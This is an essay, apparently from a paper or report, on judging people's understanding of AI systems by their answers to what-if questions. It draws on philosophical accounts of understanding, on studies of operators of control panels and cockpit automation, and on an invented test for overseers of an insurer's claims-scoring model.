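Regularities in an AI system's output can mislead people in the same way. Suppose a loan officer notices that people who apply at a branch get higher scores than people who apply online. She can use this pattern to guess scores fairly well. But the model may ignore where people apply, and branch customers may score higher because they tend to be older and have longer credit histories. In that case, an online applicant would have got the same score at a branch. If the officer used the pattern to answer this what-if question, she would wrongly predict a higher score, even though the pattern is real.

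In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), the philosophers Kuorikoski and Ylikoski base their account of understanding on Woodward's account of explanation. They treat every explanation as an answer to why one thing happened rather than another, such as why a bank refused an applicant rather than accepting her. A good answer identifies a factor that would have changed the decision had it been different, so anyone who grasps the answer can also say what would have happened in that case. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that understanding is the ability to draw correct what-if inferences. A person understands more when they can draw more of these inferences or draw them more precisely, although some matter more than others, in theory or in practice.

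What-if questions let other people check whether someone understands. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski point out that we judge whether a person understands a thing by seeing whether they can make the relevant inferences, not by looking into their mind. Feeling that you understand something is different from understanding it, and a poor guide to whether you do. The inferences also have to be right, so an assessor needs an *answer key*, a set of correct answers that does not depend on what the people taking the test believe.

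### Barman and colleagues' benchmark

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposed turning this idea into a test. The paper, which De Regt co-wrote, recast his criterion for intelligible theories as an ability to draw *counterfactual* inferences, which concern circumstances that do not hold. On this account, how well someone understands a phenomenon depends on whether they have a sufficiently complete representation of it, can explain it consistently and in agreement with observation, and can draw a broad range of relevant and correct counterfactual inferences about it.

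A what-question asks for information, such as the charge of the electron. A why-question asks for an explanation, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. A what-if question asks what would happen if something were different, for example if the spring holding a bobbing weight were stiffer, or if it broke. A student who knows that the period is *T* = 2π√(*m*/*k*), where *m* is the mass and *k* the stiffness, can work out that a spring four times as stiff halves the period. If the spring breaks, the student has to know that the formula no longer applies.

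The score would depend on the number of correct answers, with some questions counting more than others, and the pass mark would depend on the context. Barman and colleagues want experts in each field to write questions in varied formats and at several levels of difficulty, and to keep the answers off the internet. They offer a framework and some guidelines, but leave scientific communities to produce the tests. They defend judging both people and machines by what they can do, arguing that teachers already judge students by exams and exercises rather than by inspecting their brains.

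De Jong and De Haro adopt only the what-if questions because they think anyone who can answer these can also answer the other two types. Barman and colleagues make a similar assumption but keep all three types, because a person who can explain something but can't yet reason about alternatives has still understood part of it. The assumption is doubtful. De Jong and De Haro require a driver to know *why* petrol ruins a diesel engine, but a driver who knows only that it does can correctly answer "What if I filled up with petrol?"

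More what-if questions would probably expose him, such as what he could do if he noticed the mistake before starting the engine. A driver who knows that the damage begins when petrol circulates through the fuel system will see that a garage can still drain the tank. Someone who knows why can answer more related questions, so an assessor who drops the why-questions has to ask several what-if questions about the same point.

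### The questions for artefacts

The argument for technology follows the one for science. De Jong and De Haro argue that to know when and how to use an artefact for a given aim, a person must infer what it would do in other circumstances or if it were altered. What-if questions, they argue, test these inferences. Someone who can use a microwave, for example, can tell how heating a frozen meal will differ from heating a fresh one.

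The claim that proper use requires inference is the doubtful step in the argument. De Jong and De Haro support it mainly by a parallel with science, which they call a heuristic. The claim is plausible where conditions vary, but a person who heats the same soup in the same bowl every day needs hardly any inference. Many people operate AI systems in roughly this way until something changes. For them, what-if questions test whether they could cope with a change rather than whether they can do their current work.

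Performance questions, which test operational understanding, concern changed conditions and malfunctions. De Jong and De Haro ask how different weather would affect a car, and how the driver could adjust to stop at a traffic sign in time. A driver who knows that rain lengthens the stopping distance, but not that she should therefore brake earlier, has answered only half the question. Their crane driver has to know how the angle of the slings affects the weight that the crane can safely lift. If two slings hold a load, each bears a force of about 58 per cent of the load's weight when both are at 60 degrees to the horizontal, and a force equal to the whole weight when both are at 30 degrees.

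Structure questions test technical understanding through hypothetical changes to the artefact. De Jong and De Haro ask what would happen to a machine's measuring accuracy if its designers replaced the red laser with a blue one, which has a shorter wavelength. They do not give the answer, which depends on the machine. If the machine measures distance by counting wavelengths, blue light gives it a finer scale. But if the detector responds poorly to blue light, some or all of the gain may disappear. A good answer therefore has to consider how the change affects the whole machine.

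Appropriateness questions test functional understanding. They concern what would happen if the aim changed, and whether the artefact would still suit the new aim. For example, one could ask whether an MRI scanner would be suitable for checking the quality of fruit. De Jong and De Haro's own examples are less well chosen, because they assume that the technology helps. One is how AI-driven diagnostics would "enhance the effectiveness and reach" of healthcare, and the other is how autonomous vehicles would help reduce traffic in congested cities. A person with good functional understanding might reply that self-driving cars would make traffic worse, and a fair test has to allow for that answer.

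The same change can also raise different types of question. If a bank replaces its scoring model, one can ask how accurate the new scores would be (a structure question) or whether scoring would still be a good way to decide on loans (an appropriateness question).

De Jong and De Haro judge the breadth and depth of a person's understanding by the number and complexity of the questions the person answers correctly. By complexity they mean specificity, so "Does rain affect braking?" is a simple question, while asking how much earlier to brake at 80 kilometres an hour on worn tyres is a complex one. They do not aim to provide a numerical measure, and neither criterion would work as one without some refinement. Anyone can generate a thousand questions about a scoring model by raising an applicant's income one euro at a time. A specific question can also be easy. Asking what a 5 per cent pay cut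 would do to one applicant's score is more specific than asking what a recession would do to the model, but much easier to think through. Barman and colleagues regard questions about outside disturbances, like the broken spring, as more general and of a higher level. Like Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, they suggest weighting questions by importance, which seems better than counting them or ranking them by detail.

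### Does understanding consist in the answers?

De Jong and De Haro also claim that technological understanding "consists in" making correct what-if inferences. On this view, making those inferences is the understanding itself, whereas on a weaker view it is only evidence of understanding, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. But several kinds of people seem to give the right answers without understanding, or to understand without giving the right answers.

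A person could pass the test by memorising the answers. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski deny that memorising true statements amounts to understanding, which for them requires putting knowledge to use. The remedy is to ask new questions. To measure how much a student has learned from a teacher, Barman and colleagues recommend a second test that covers the same material with different questions. If a bank asks the same twenty questions every year, the test will not work, because colleagues will pass the answers on. But relying on memory is not always cheating. An officer who has memorised the rule that scores are less reliable for people with short credit histories, and who applies it to an applicant unlike any she has seen, is drawing an inference.

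A clerk with a table of a scoring model's outputs for every combination of inputs could answer any question about changed inputs by looking up the right row, apparently without understanding anything. Asking new questions would not prevent this, because the table already contains every answer. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar device in 1981 to argue that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. If each input can take ten values, a model with twelve inputs would need a table of a trillion rows, but a model with three would need only a thousand, which a bank could produce in an afternoon.

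Defenders of the stronger view can point out that understanding consists in correct inferences, and that looking up a row is not much of an inference. That is fair, but it means a high score is only evidence of understanding, because a test records answers rather than inferences. In practice, an assessor can also ask about changes to the system's structure or aims, such as a new data supplier or using the scores to choose job applicants. Someone relying on the table couldn't look up the answers, because it has no rows for these changes, and a table that covered them all would be endless.

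It is harder to judge whether someone understands a model when their right answers come from a wrong picture of it. Suppose an officer believes that the model marks down people from poor districts. It actually marks down short credit histories, but newcomers to her town tend to have short histories and mostly live in poor districts, so she usually predicts the score correctly. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would say that she understands the model to the extent that her inferences about it are correct. They hold that a model can explain something without being true as a whole, provided that it gets the relevant dependency right. Stuart similarly allows that early chemists could understand combustion in practice while believing in phlogiston, a substance that does not exist.

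The officer, however, has the dependency wrong, and asking about a newcomer in a rich district would reveal this. That question is an intervention in Woodward's sense, because it changes one factor and keeps the other the same. If a false picture led to the right answer to every such question, it would be hard to say what harm it did. But a real test has a limited number of questions, and an assessor who does not suspect the mistake may never ask the one that reveals it.

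Finally, some skilled operators act well but cannot explain what they do. Stuart cites Poliseli, who studied ecologists for four years and found that they often developed their skills before anyone had spelled out the corresponding methods. Stuart thinks we should expect this, because people have to discover and master a new method by trial before they can describe its steps. Such people would fail a written test, and the stronger view seems to imply that they do not understand what they are doing.

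The best reply is that people can answer what-if questions without using words. De Jong and De Haro note that one can often turn a what-if question into a question about *how* to achieve the aim in the new conditions. An operator can answer this by choosing an action in a described or simulated case. If he chooses well, he has made the inference even if he cannot state it. An overseer, however, needs some ability to put things into words, because she may have to warn a manager about a problem before it happens.

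An assessor does not need the stronger view that understanding consists in answering every what-if question correctly. These replies all depend on asking more questions or different ones, and the assessor could always ask another. Even if the stronger view were true, a score on twenty questions would only be evidence of how the deployer would answer the rest.

### Running the system to get the answer

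The lookup table may be far-fetched, but most deployers can use the system itself almost as well. An officer can find out what would happen if an applicant earned less by changing the income and running the model again. This does not meet De Jong and De Haro's criterion for intelligible artefacts, which requires a person to recognise the consequences without operating the artefact.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski take a much more generous view of outside aids. Their main example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether a city could become segregated even if nobody wanted it to. He represented the city as a checkerboard with two kinds of resident and some empty squares. Residents who are unhappy with their neighbourhood move to another square. The board can become highly segregated even if residents only want to avoid being in a small minority, say less than a third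 of their neighbourhood. Hardly anyone could work this out in their head, because every move changes the neighbourhood for other people. People can work it out with a board or a computer, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that the modeller and the model together understand segregation.

Barman and colleagues also want to measure the understanding of "model-augmented humans", and they accept information from databases and the internet. But they advise examiners to limit access to the answers online. These positions are compatible if an aid may supply material for an inference but not the finished answer.

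The disagreement with De Jong and De Haro is smaller than it looks, because a checkerboard only stands in for a city, whereas the scoring model is the thing the officer is supposed to understand. Calculating on paper whether a load will tip a crane is clearly reasoning, and lifting the load is clearly operating the crane. The difference is less obvious with software, because a test copy of a scoring model has no customers waiting for its decisions but is still the same model. It seems right to count running the copy as operating the artefact, because the officer gets the output without having to recognise anything.

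When a bank can rerun its model in a second, its officers often don't need to predict the scores. But a rerun only covers questions that somebody thought to ask, and it shows what the model would do, not what would happen as a result. If a bank reruns last year's applications with a lower cut-off, it learns how many more loans it would have made, but not how many of the extra borrowers would have repaid, because it refused them. Similarly, analysts can imitate a recession by lowering every applicant's income by a tenth, but in a real recession people with the same income may also become less likely to repay than the model predicts.

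Kuorikoski and Ylikoski describe the same weakness in scientists who use simulations built by others. Someone who uses a simulation merely as an aid cannot tell what would happen if parts of it changed, or where it properly applies. In a bank, such a person might do very well on performance questions but poorly on structure and appropriateness questions.

### Asking an AI assistant

An AI assistant can try to answer questions that a rerun does not answer, such as how borrowers behave in a recession. With the right access, it can also run the test copy itself. It will usually give reasons, which make its answers more useful, but also more persuasive when they are wrong.

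Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six leading language models 220 open-ended what-if questions, such as what would have happened if people had never widely adopted smartphones. A seventh model broke each answer into causal steps, judged whether its text supported each step, and marked the answer against a list of points for that question. The best of the six, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100. Wang and colleagues found that fluent answers often skipped causal links or drifted away from the premise.

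These results are weak evidence of how accurate an assistant would be on a bank's own system. The questions had no single correct answer, so the scores measure how well the answers were argued, not whether they were right. GPT-5.4, which marked the answers, came from the same developer as the winning model, and newer models have come out since. For a bank, the information available to the assistant probably matters more. Without documentation and test results for the bank's scoring model, even an excellent assistant can only describe how such models usually behave.

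### What an open-book test would measure

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski suggest finding out what an aid contributes by comparing the correct what-if inferences that people can draw with it and without it. An assessor could test people twice, using different questions of similar difficulty. Suppose an overseer gets nine out of twenty right on her own, and seventeen with a test copy and an assistant. Only the score of nine bears on whether the model is intelligible to her in De Jong and De Haro's sense, since the seventeen measures what she and her tools can do together.

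A bank needs to know both numbers. The higher one is the better guide to how the overseer will do on an ordinary working day, if she has time to use the tools. The lower one matters when she has to decide with a customer at the desk, or when the provider has updated the live model but not the test copy. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would also check whether the aid gives people false beliefs about their own abilities, as it has if the overseer now expects to get seventeen right without help.

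An open-book test also calls for different questions. When she has a test copy to use, asking what the score would be if income fell by a fifth shows only whether she can operate it. It would reveal more to ask which cases she would run to find out whether the model treats recent immigrants differently, and what she still would not know afterwards. Her result would be valid only for the tools she used, so a bank that switched to another assistant would have to test her again.

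Stuart would not accept either score as proof of understanding, because what he calls pragmatic understanding requires robust skills that people deserve credit for gaining. Naturally good eyesight is only an ability, because people do nothing to acquire it, but spotting a tumour in an X-ray counts as understanding because it takes training. Stuart therefore objects that Barman and colleagues' benchmark, which tests for a broad range of correct counterfactual inferences, could be measuring a mere ability that most AI systems may already have. He denies that current AI has pragmatic understanding because he agrees with most philosophers that it cannot bear responsibility.

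Stuart is, however, fairly willing to credit people who use AI with understanding. He thinks someone who learns to use a tool well comes to understand the tool and, indirectly, whatever she uses it on. He even holds that any laboratory that uses AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, because the scientists and their instruments together have the necessary abilities and skills. By the same reasoning, a bank as a whole could understand its scoring model even if no single employee could answer all the questions. But an overseer who pastes each question into an assistant and copies out the reply has shown no skill with the scoring model, even if every answer is correct.

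An assessor does not need to decide whether the overseer deserves credit. The bank wants to know whether she will be right next month, and a colleague who could predict the model without effort would be just as safe. Stuart's demand for robustness is more useful. He regards a skill as better developed the more it withstands changes in the environment, and an assessor can check this by asking new questions after the provider has changed the model.

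## Have such questions worked for older machines?

Researchers have long studied what people do when a machine is new to them or goes wrong. Some of their experiments compare how people manage in ordinary operation with how they manage when something changes. This comes close to validating what-if tests, though the researchers did not set out to do that.

### Where routine ends

The phrase "beyond routine operation" is vague, because what is routine for one person may be new to another. Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, had designed a nuclear reactor's control room and studied how technicians found faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols, and Other Distinctions* (1983) gives the phrase a more precise meaning by separating three levels of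 behaviour.

*Skill-based* behaviour is smooth and largely automatic, like a driver's small corrections to the steering. In *rule-based* behaviour, people recognise a situation and apply a rule they have learned, as when a driver sees a warning light and pulls over. *Knowledge-based* behaviour starts when no rule fits. People then have to use their idea of how the machine works to predict what each possible action would do before choosing one.

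An operator can use the same instrument at all three levels. Suppose he controls the flow of water through a pipe. While he nudges a valve to keep the flow meter's needle steady, the reading is what Rasmussen calls a signal. If he has learned to open a second valve whenever the reading is low, the reading is a sign. If the reading makes no sense and he starts to wonder whether the pipe is leaking or the meter has failed, the reading is a symbol, which he can reason with.

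Answering a what-if question takes the same kind of reasoning as knowledge-based behaviour, unless the person has already learned a rule that covers the case. People make different mistakes at each level. Johnson's online notes, *Rasmussen*, list misjudging the situation and applying the wrong rule as rule-based errors, and incomplete or incorrect knowledge as a knowledge-based error. Someone with incomplete knowledge can do routine work for years before anybody notices the gap.

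### A control panel learned by rote

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to make one of four indicator lights flash on a small control panel that also had a power switch, a selector knob and two buttons. Half of the participants learned the steps by rote. The other half were first told that the panel operated the phaser bank, or ray gun, of the starship in *Star Trek*, and learned how it worked. In this account, power flowed from the ship through an energy booster into a main and a secondary accumulator, which stored it. The knob selected an accumulator, and the matching button released its power to the phaser bank.

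Both groups then learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults, and practised each until they got it right three times in a row. Over three tests, the last a week later, people who knew the mechanism used a correct procedure 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the rote group. They were also faster and found more shortcuts. For example, if the booster's light stayed off, they often realised that nothing else could work and shut the system down at once. After a week, they took a shortcut in 48 per cent of the cases that allowed one, compared with 16 per cent for the rote group.

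The results of the last test varied a great deal with the situation:

| Situation, one week after training | Correct, rote group | Correct, group that knew the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, main accumulator | 95% | 99% |
| Normal operation, secondary accumulator | 87% | 97% |
| Average of the eight faults | 51% | 59% |
| Secondary accumulator fails when needed | 63% | 100% |
| Main accumulator fails when needed | 53% | 44% |
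| Phaser bank fails when using the main accumulator | 21% | 11% |

Both groups did well in normal operation but got only a little over half of the faults right. A supervisor who had watched only normal operation would have thought nearly everyone competent. However, knowing the mechanism helped about equally in normal operation and with faults, by seven or eight percentage points, and the group that knew it did slightly worse on two of the faults. Each group had only 18 or 19 people by then, and each person faced each fault only once, so the small differences mean little.

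Nearly everyone got the phaser bank's failure wrong. Most people in both groups tried switching to the other accumulator, which counted as an error because the main accumulator's light was on, so the fault had to be further along. Kieras and Bovair think people had merged the fault procedures into a single rule, to always try the other accumulator before giving up. In Rasmussen's terms this is a rule-based error, and knowing the mechanism did not prevent it. The group that knew the mechanism also concluded that the device was broken, without first pressing the firing button, about three times as often as the rote group.

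The participants had learned a procedure for every fault, so these tests mostly measured rule-based behaviour. In a second experiment, ten students had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. On their first pass through the eight faults, the five who knew the mechanism needed an average of 9.2 actions per fault, and the other five needed 23.1. The five who didn't know it searched largely by trial and error, and some suspected the experimenters of tricking them. By the last pass the groups needed 8.4 and 8.2 actions respectively, so practice had made up for not knowing the mechanism, at least for these eight faults. The experiment did not test whether the groups could then handle a new fault equally well.

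In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) tested which part of the explanation had helped by giving 30 people different versions of it. Those who knew how the controls connected to the components needed an average of 6.3 actions to work out a procedure, compared with 21.0 for those who did not. Reading about phasers and the invented physics behind them made no significant difference. Only ten people lacked the information about the controls, but the large gap suggests that an assessor should ask how the things an operator can change affect what the system does, and leave out the general theory.

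Kieras and Bovair did not think every operator needs to know how a machine works. Teaching the mechanism took 19 minutes on average but saved only about 13 minutes in learning the procedures. They argue that such knowledge may be useless if a device is very simple or the procedure is well practised. An explanation that people misremember may even make them worse at operating the device.

These experiments tested operational understanding, because participants had to cope with faults but never had to alter the panel's design. The quiz on the mechanism included what-if questions, such as what would happen if someone pressed the secondary button while the knob was set to the main accumulator (nothing would). But only the group that had studied the mechanism took the quiz, and they all had to get every answer right before they could continue. The experiments therefore show that people who have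 learned to answer such questions do better on average than people who have not, but not that a higher score predicts better operation.

### Brakes and pumps

People can also remember an explanation without being able to use it. Mayer (1989), in *Models for Understanding*, reviewed 20 studies from his laboratory that tested memory and use separately. In two of them, students read a 1,200-word passage on how car brakes work. For some students, the passage included labelled diagrams of how pressing the pedal forces fluid through tubes and pushes the brake shoes against the drum. The tests covered the exact wording, the main ideas, and *transfer*, which means using the explanation to solve problems that the passage did not discuss, such as how to make brakes more reliable.

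In the two experiments, students who had the diagrams gave 61 and 65 per cent more good solutions to the transfer problems than students who did not. They also recalled 46 and 23 per cent more of the main ideas, but did 5 and 8 per cent worse on the exact wording. In the abstract of the original paper, Mayer describes further control groups that had unlabelled diagrams or labels alone. He reports that labelled diagrams improved transfer but not recognition of the wording, so a test of the wording would have missed the benefit.

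Experiments with a bicycle pump gave a similar result. *Effects Of Animation and Narration* describes how Mayer and Anderson taught people with an animation of the pump, a spoken explanation, or both. The groups remembered about the same amount, but people who saw the animation while hearing the explanation were better at solving problems. Mayer (1997) later reviewed eight studies of this kind and found that adding pictures to a verbal explanation increased the number of creative solutions by a median of more than 75 per cent.

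Asking how to make brakes more reliable is a structure question, so these studies tested technical understanding, which Kieras and Bovair's did not. Asking why a pump delivers no air would be a performance question about a malfunction. But nobody had to drive a car or pump up a tyre, so the studies cannot show whether people's routine skill matches their performance on what-if questions. They did show that how well people remembered the text did not match how well they could reason from it.

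The percentages are also less impressive than they look, because Mayer reports relative gains without the underlying scores. A 61 per cent gain could mean about three good ideas instead of two. The benefit disappeared among high-aptitude students, perhaps because they already had a better mental model of the system or could quickly form one. More explanation can even do harm. When Mayer (2007) added lessons on bicycle and train brakes to one on car brakes, students did worse on both retention and transfer.

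### Pilots and cockpit automation

The participants in these studies were mostly students dealing with something new. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) instead studied 20 airline pilots. The experiment also appeared in a journal in 1994. Fourteen pilots had flown aircraft with computerised cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing training on the Boeing 737-300. Each pilot flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco using the flight management system, which can steer the aircraft along a programmed route. The system has many modes and sometimes switches between them without a command from the pilot. During quiet moments, the researchers asked what would happen, or what the pilot would do, if something went wrong.

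Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. On seven other tasks, more than 14 did poorly. In one of these, pilots were asked just before take-off how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle is still driving the engines towards take-off power, so the pilot has to disconnect it before pulling the throttle levers back, or they will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. Four included it, but one of them did not know why it was necessary and thought it was just standard procedure. His answer is a small counterexample to De Jong and De Haro's assumption that anyone who can answer a what-if question can also answer the why-question behind it.

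Small changes to a question also made a large difference to how many pilots answered correctly. During the descent, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. When asked, 54 per cent knew what the loss would mean at their current height of about 3,000 feet, but only 15 per cent knew how the effects would differ below 1,500 feet. Pilots also struggled with a question about leaving the automatic approach mode, which they might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Seven did not know any way to do it, and only three knew all three ways.

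The questions tested operational understanding, and pilots who were skilled at routine operation could still do poorly on them. Experience made a major difference in only three of the tasks. In one of these, nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew what the system would do if they climbed too steeply, but none of the six trainees did. Sarter and Woods conclude that pilots become proficient in standard operations but still have gaps after considerable experience. One reason is that the situations that would reveal these gaps are rare. Another is that the displays make it hard to see what the automation is doing, so pilots learn less from the situations they do meet.

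Fifteen per cent of the pilots understood how the automatic throttle behaved during take-off but could not apply this to the aborted take-off. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. These pilots would have passed a test of the facts, so it is better to ask about a particular situation.

These results do not show that pilots misunderstand 70 per cent of the system, because Sarter and Woods chose situations that had caused trouble in their earlier research, and their 20 participants were volunteers. The pilots also described how they would abort the take-off instead of doing it. Two said they would hold the throttle levers back by hand, which would have worked. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not understand the automatic throttle would think of this in time, but only a simulated take-off could have tested that.

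The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing findings that pilots miss 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes, even though the display highlights them with a green box. Some pilots also wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan.

### Why self-ratings are not enough

After the flight, one pilot told Sarter and Woods, "I never knew that I did not know this." They found more problems, and more serious ones, than they had expected from surveys in which pilots rated their own understanding. They see this as some indication that pilots are overconfident.

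Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied this kind of overconfidence in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). In their first experiment, they explained a 1-to-7 scale of understanding to 16 Yale graduate students, who used it to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. The students then wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and stayed low after they answered a further question, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

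In later experiments the ratings fell much less for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for procedures, such as baking biscuits. This fits Buschmeier and colleagues' expectation that people misjudge what they understand more than what they can do. An overseer may well be right that she can use a scoring system, but she is less likely to be right that she understands how it works.

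Experts may not be much better than laypeople at judging their own understanding. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, but adds that scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper that draws on Keil's experiments, also takes seriously the possibility that scientists overestimate how well they understand things.

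Explaining how a lock works comes closest to technical understanding, although it is not the same as answering a what-if question. Rozenblit and Keil did not test whether people could use the devices, but presumably nearly all of them could open a zip. Their main result was a change in self-ratings, so we cannot infer from it how many what-if questions the students would have got wrong. The result is still a strong argument against relying on self-ratings, as most AI literacy scales do. The students learned nothing new about the devices between the first two ratings, but trying to explain one changed their ratings, so the first rating cannot have been a good measure of what they knew.

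### Scores, aims and correct answers

None of these researchers gave operators a what-if test and then checked whether those with higher scores dealt better with a new fault. Kieras and Bovair let nobody continue without a perfect score, and Mayer's students did not operate anything. Sarter and Woods reported their results by task, so their results do not show whether the pilots who answered well also flew well. There is good evidence that what-if questions can reveal gaps in understanding, but much less reason to think that someone with 17 correct answers is a safer operator than someone with 14.

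Nobody tested functional understanding either. Sarter and Woods came closest when they let pilots choose between two modes for the same manoeuvre at low altitude. Nearly all the experienced pilots chose the quicker one, while five of the six trainees chose one that required more programming. Those pilots were matching a means to an end, but someone else had defined the job, and they did not have to consider whether the automation was the right way to achieve the airline's aims.

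Somebody could also describe how each of these machines worked, so the researchers could find out the correct answers. Kieras and Bovair could take them from their own diagram, and the engineers who built the automatic throttle could say what it would do at 40 knots. Nobody can draw a comparable diagram of a large learned system, so an assessor has to find the correct answers another way, and the deployer's staff cannot get the kind of explanation that helped people with the control panel.

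## How could a what-if test for an AI deployer be built and scored?

Nobody appears to have published a what-if test for the staff of an organisation that uses AI. The closest equivalents are compliance checklists, which mostly cover what an organisation has arranged rather than what its staff can predict. For example, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a guiding question on whether overseers have received documentation or training on how the system works. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) catalogues ways to verify compliance. One of its entries on oversight is to confirm that a person can take control of the system at any time, which it classes as a control rather than a test.

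Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, contrast checklists with empirical tests, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can complete it even if its oversight does not work. An empirical test is more convincing, but it requires people trained in running experiments, and it is unclear how often to repeat it when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues call for a middle ground. A what-if test could be one, because it asks people for predictions that can be right or wrong, and nobody has to wait for the system to fail.

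An invented example shows what such a test might look like. A home insurer receives 1,000 claims a week. A language model licensed from another company reads each claim and scores how simple it should be to settle, from 0 to 100. Claims that score 80 or more go on a fast track, where a clerk pays them after a brief check. The rest go to an experienced claims handler. A few senior handlers oversee the system and can move any claim from one queue to the other.

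### A trained model as an artefact

To write structure questions, an assessor first has to decide what the structure is. De Jong and De Haro did not apply their four-part analysis of an artefact to software, but it fits the claims system fairly well:

| Part | In the claims system | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| *X*, structure | The model's weights (its adjustable numbers) | The provider |
| *X*, structure | The prompt, the threshold of 80 and the link to the policy database | The insurer |
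| *P*, phenomenon | The pattern of scores that the system gives to different claims | Nobody directly, because it follows from *X* and the claims |
| *a*, direct aim | Putting each claim in the queue that an experienced handler would choose | The insurer |
| *A*, ultimate aim | Paying valid claims correctly and promptly at a reasonable cost | The insurer |

Training data is harder to classify because the running system does not contain it. Changing the data does not affect a model that has already been trained, only models trained afterwards. Questions about training data still belong with the structure questions, because developers can change a model's weights by retraining it on different data.

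The phenomenon, *P*, is the least obvious part. De Jong and De Haro define it as something that the structure produces. The model produces a score for each claim, which is like an MRI scanner's image before anyone interprets it. What-if questions are usually about many claims, so it makes sense to count the whole pattern of scores as *P*. A regularity in the outside world, such as the fact that water damage to a single room is usually simple to settle, doesn't fit the definition, because the model exploits it, much as a laser exploits a fact about light, but does not produce it.

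Distinguishing the system's pattern of scores from its direct aim helps explain how it can fail when nobody has changed it. After a flood, a claim that mentions water in one room may get the same high score as before. But the water may also have reached the wiring or the foundations, so the claim is no longer simple and the system no longer achieves its direct aim.

An assessor also needs to tell a change in circumstance from a change in structure. A workable rule is to count whatever the system keeps from one claim to the next as structure, and whatever arrives with the claims as circumstance. A new claim form is then a change in circumstance, and a new prompt is a change in structure.

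Strictly speaking, every edit to the prompt changes *X* and so creates a new artefact. An insurer that edits its prompt every week would never have time to understand any of them. For a test, the testers need only record which version of the system each question is about and check which answers have changed after an edit.

### Performance questions

These questions are for the handlers who oversee the system:

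- The insurer replaces the free-text box on its claim form with tick boxes and a 200-character summary. Will the share of claims on the fast track rise, fall or stay within two percentage points of its present level?
- A river floods a town, and 600 claims arrive in two days. Will a larger share of the fast-tracked claims turn out to need a handler, and what should you do in the first hour?
- Two customers describe the same burst pipe, one in English and one in Polish. Which claim will get the higher score?
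- The policy database stops responding for an hour. Will the system hold new claims, send them all to handlers or score them without the policy details?

The assessor can find most of the answers beforehand by running trials on a test copy, then withhold the results. For the claim form, she could take 400 old claims, rewrite them to fit the new form and run both versions. Suppose that 40 claims move onto the fast track and 12 move off it. The fast-track share has risen by 7 percentage points, give or take about 3.5, so "rise" is the right answer. If 15 moved on and 10 moved off, the rise would be about 1 point, give or take 2.5, which is too uncertain for an answer key. She would have to run more claims or drop the question. A language model may also score the same claim differently from one run to the next, so she should run the unchanged claims twice to see how many switch queues even when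 the form stays the same.

A trial shows where the system puts a claim but not whether it belongs there. To mark the flood question, the assessor could have two experienced handlers sort claims from an earlier flood without seeing the scores. What to do in the first hour is a matter of judgement, so she needs an agreed list of acceptable actions, such as raising the threshold or suspending the fast track for that postcode.

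The question about the burst pipe resembles those in an experiment described in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), where people watched an algorithm sort social media posts and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Such questions are quick to answer and easy to mark, but an assessor could fill a test with pairs that anyone would get right, or with pairs so similar that people could only guess. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of ways to find out what people understand about AI systems, therefore recommends a clear rationale for choosing cases. In the insurer's test, the two cases in each pair could differ in one respect that matters to overseers, such as language, length or whether the customer attached a photo.

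Another option is to question overseers while they work. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes a technique in which researchers stop a simulation at a random moment, blank the screen and ask people what they have noticed, what they think it means and what they expect to happen next. Only the last of these is close to a what-if question. Researchers have validated this technique, whereas *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) notes that most measures of how well people understand AI decisions have not been validated in experiments with human subjects. But the technique interrupts the work, so an insurer would have to use a simulated shift to avoid keeping real customers waiting.

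### Structure questions

These are for whoever edits the prompt, sets the threshold or approves updates:

- The provider replaces the base model with a newer one, and the insurer keeps its prompt and threshold. Will more claims score 80 or above, fewer, or about the same number?
- A manager adds "If in doubt, send the claim to a handler" to the prompt. Will this mainly remove complicated claims from the fast track, or mainly simple ones?
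- The insurer lowers the threshold from 80 to 70. How many more claims a week will go on the fast track, and how many of those will need a handler?
- The insurer connects the model to local weather records. Which kinds of claim are most likely to change queue?

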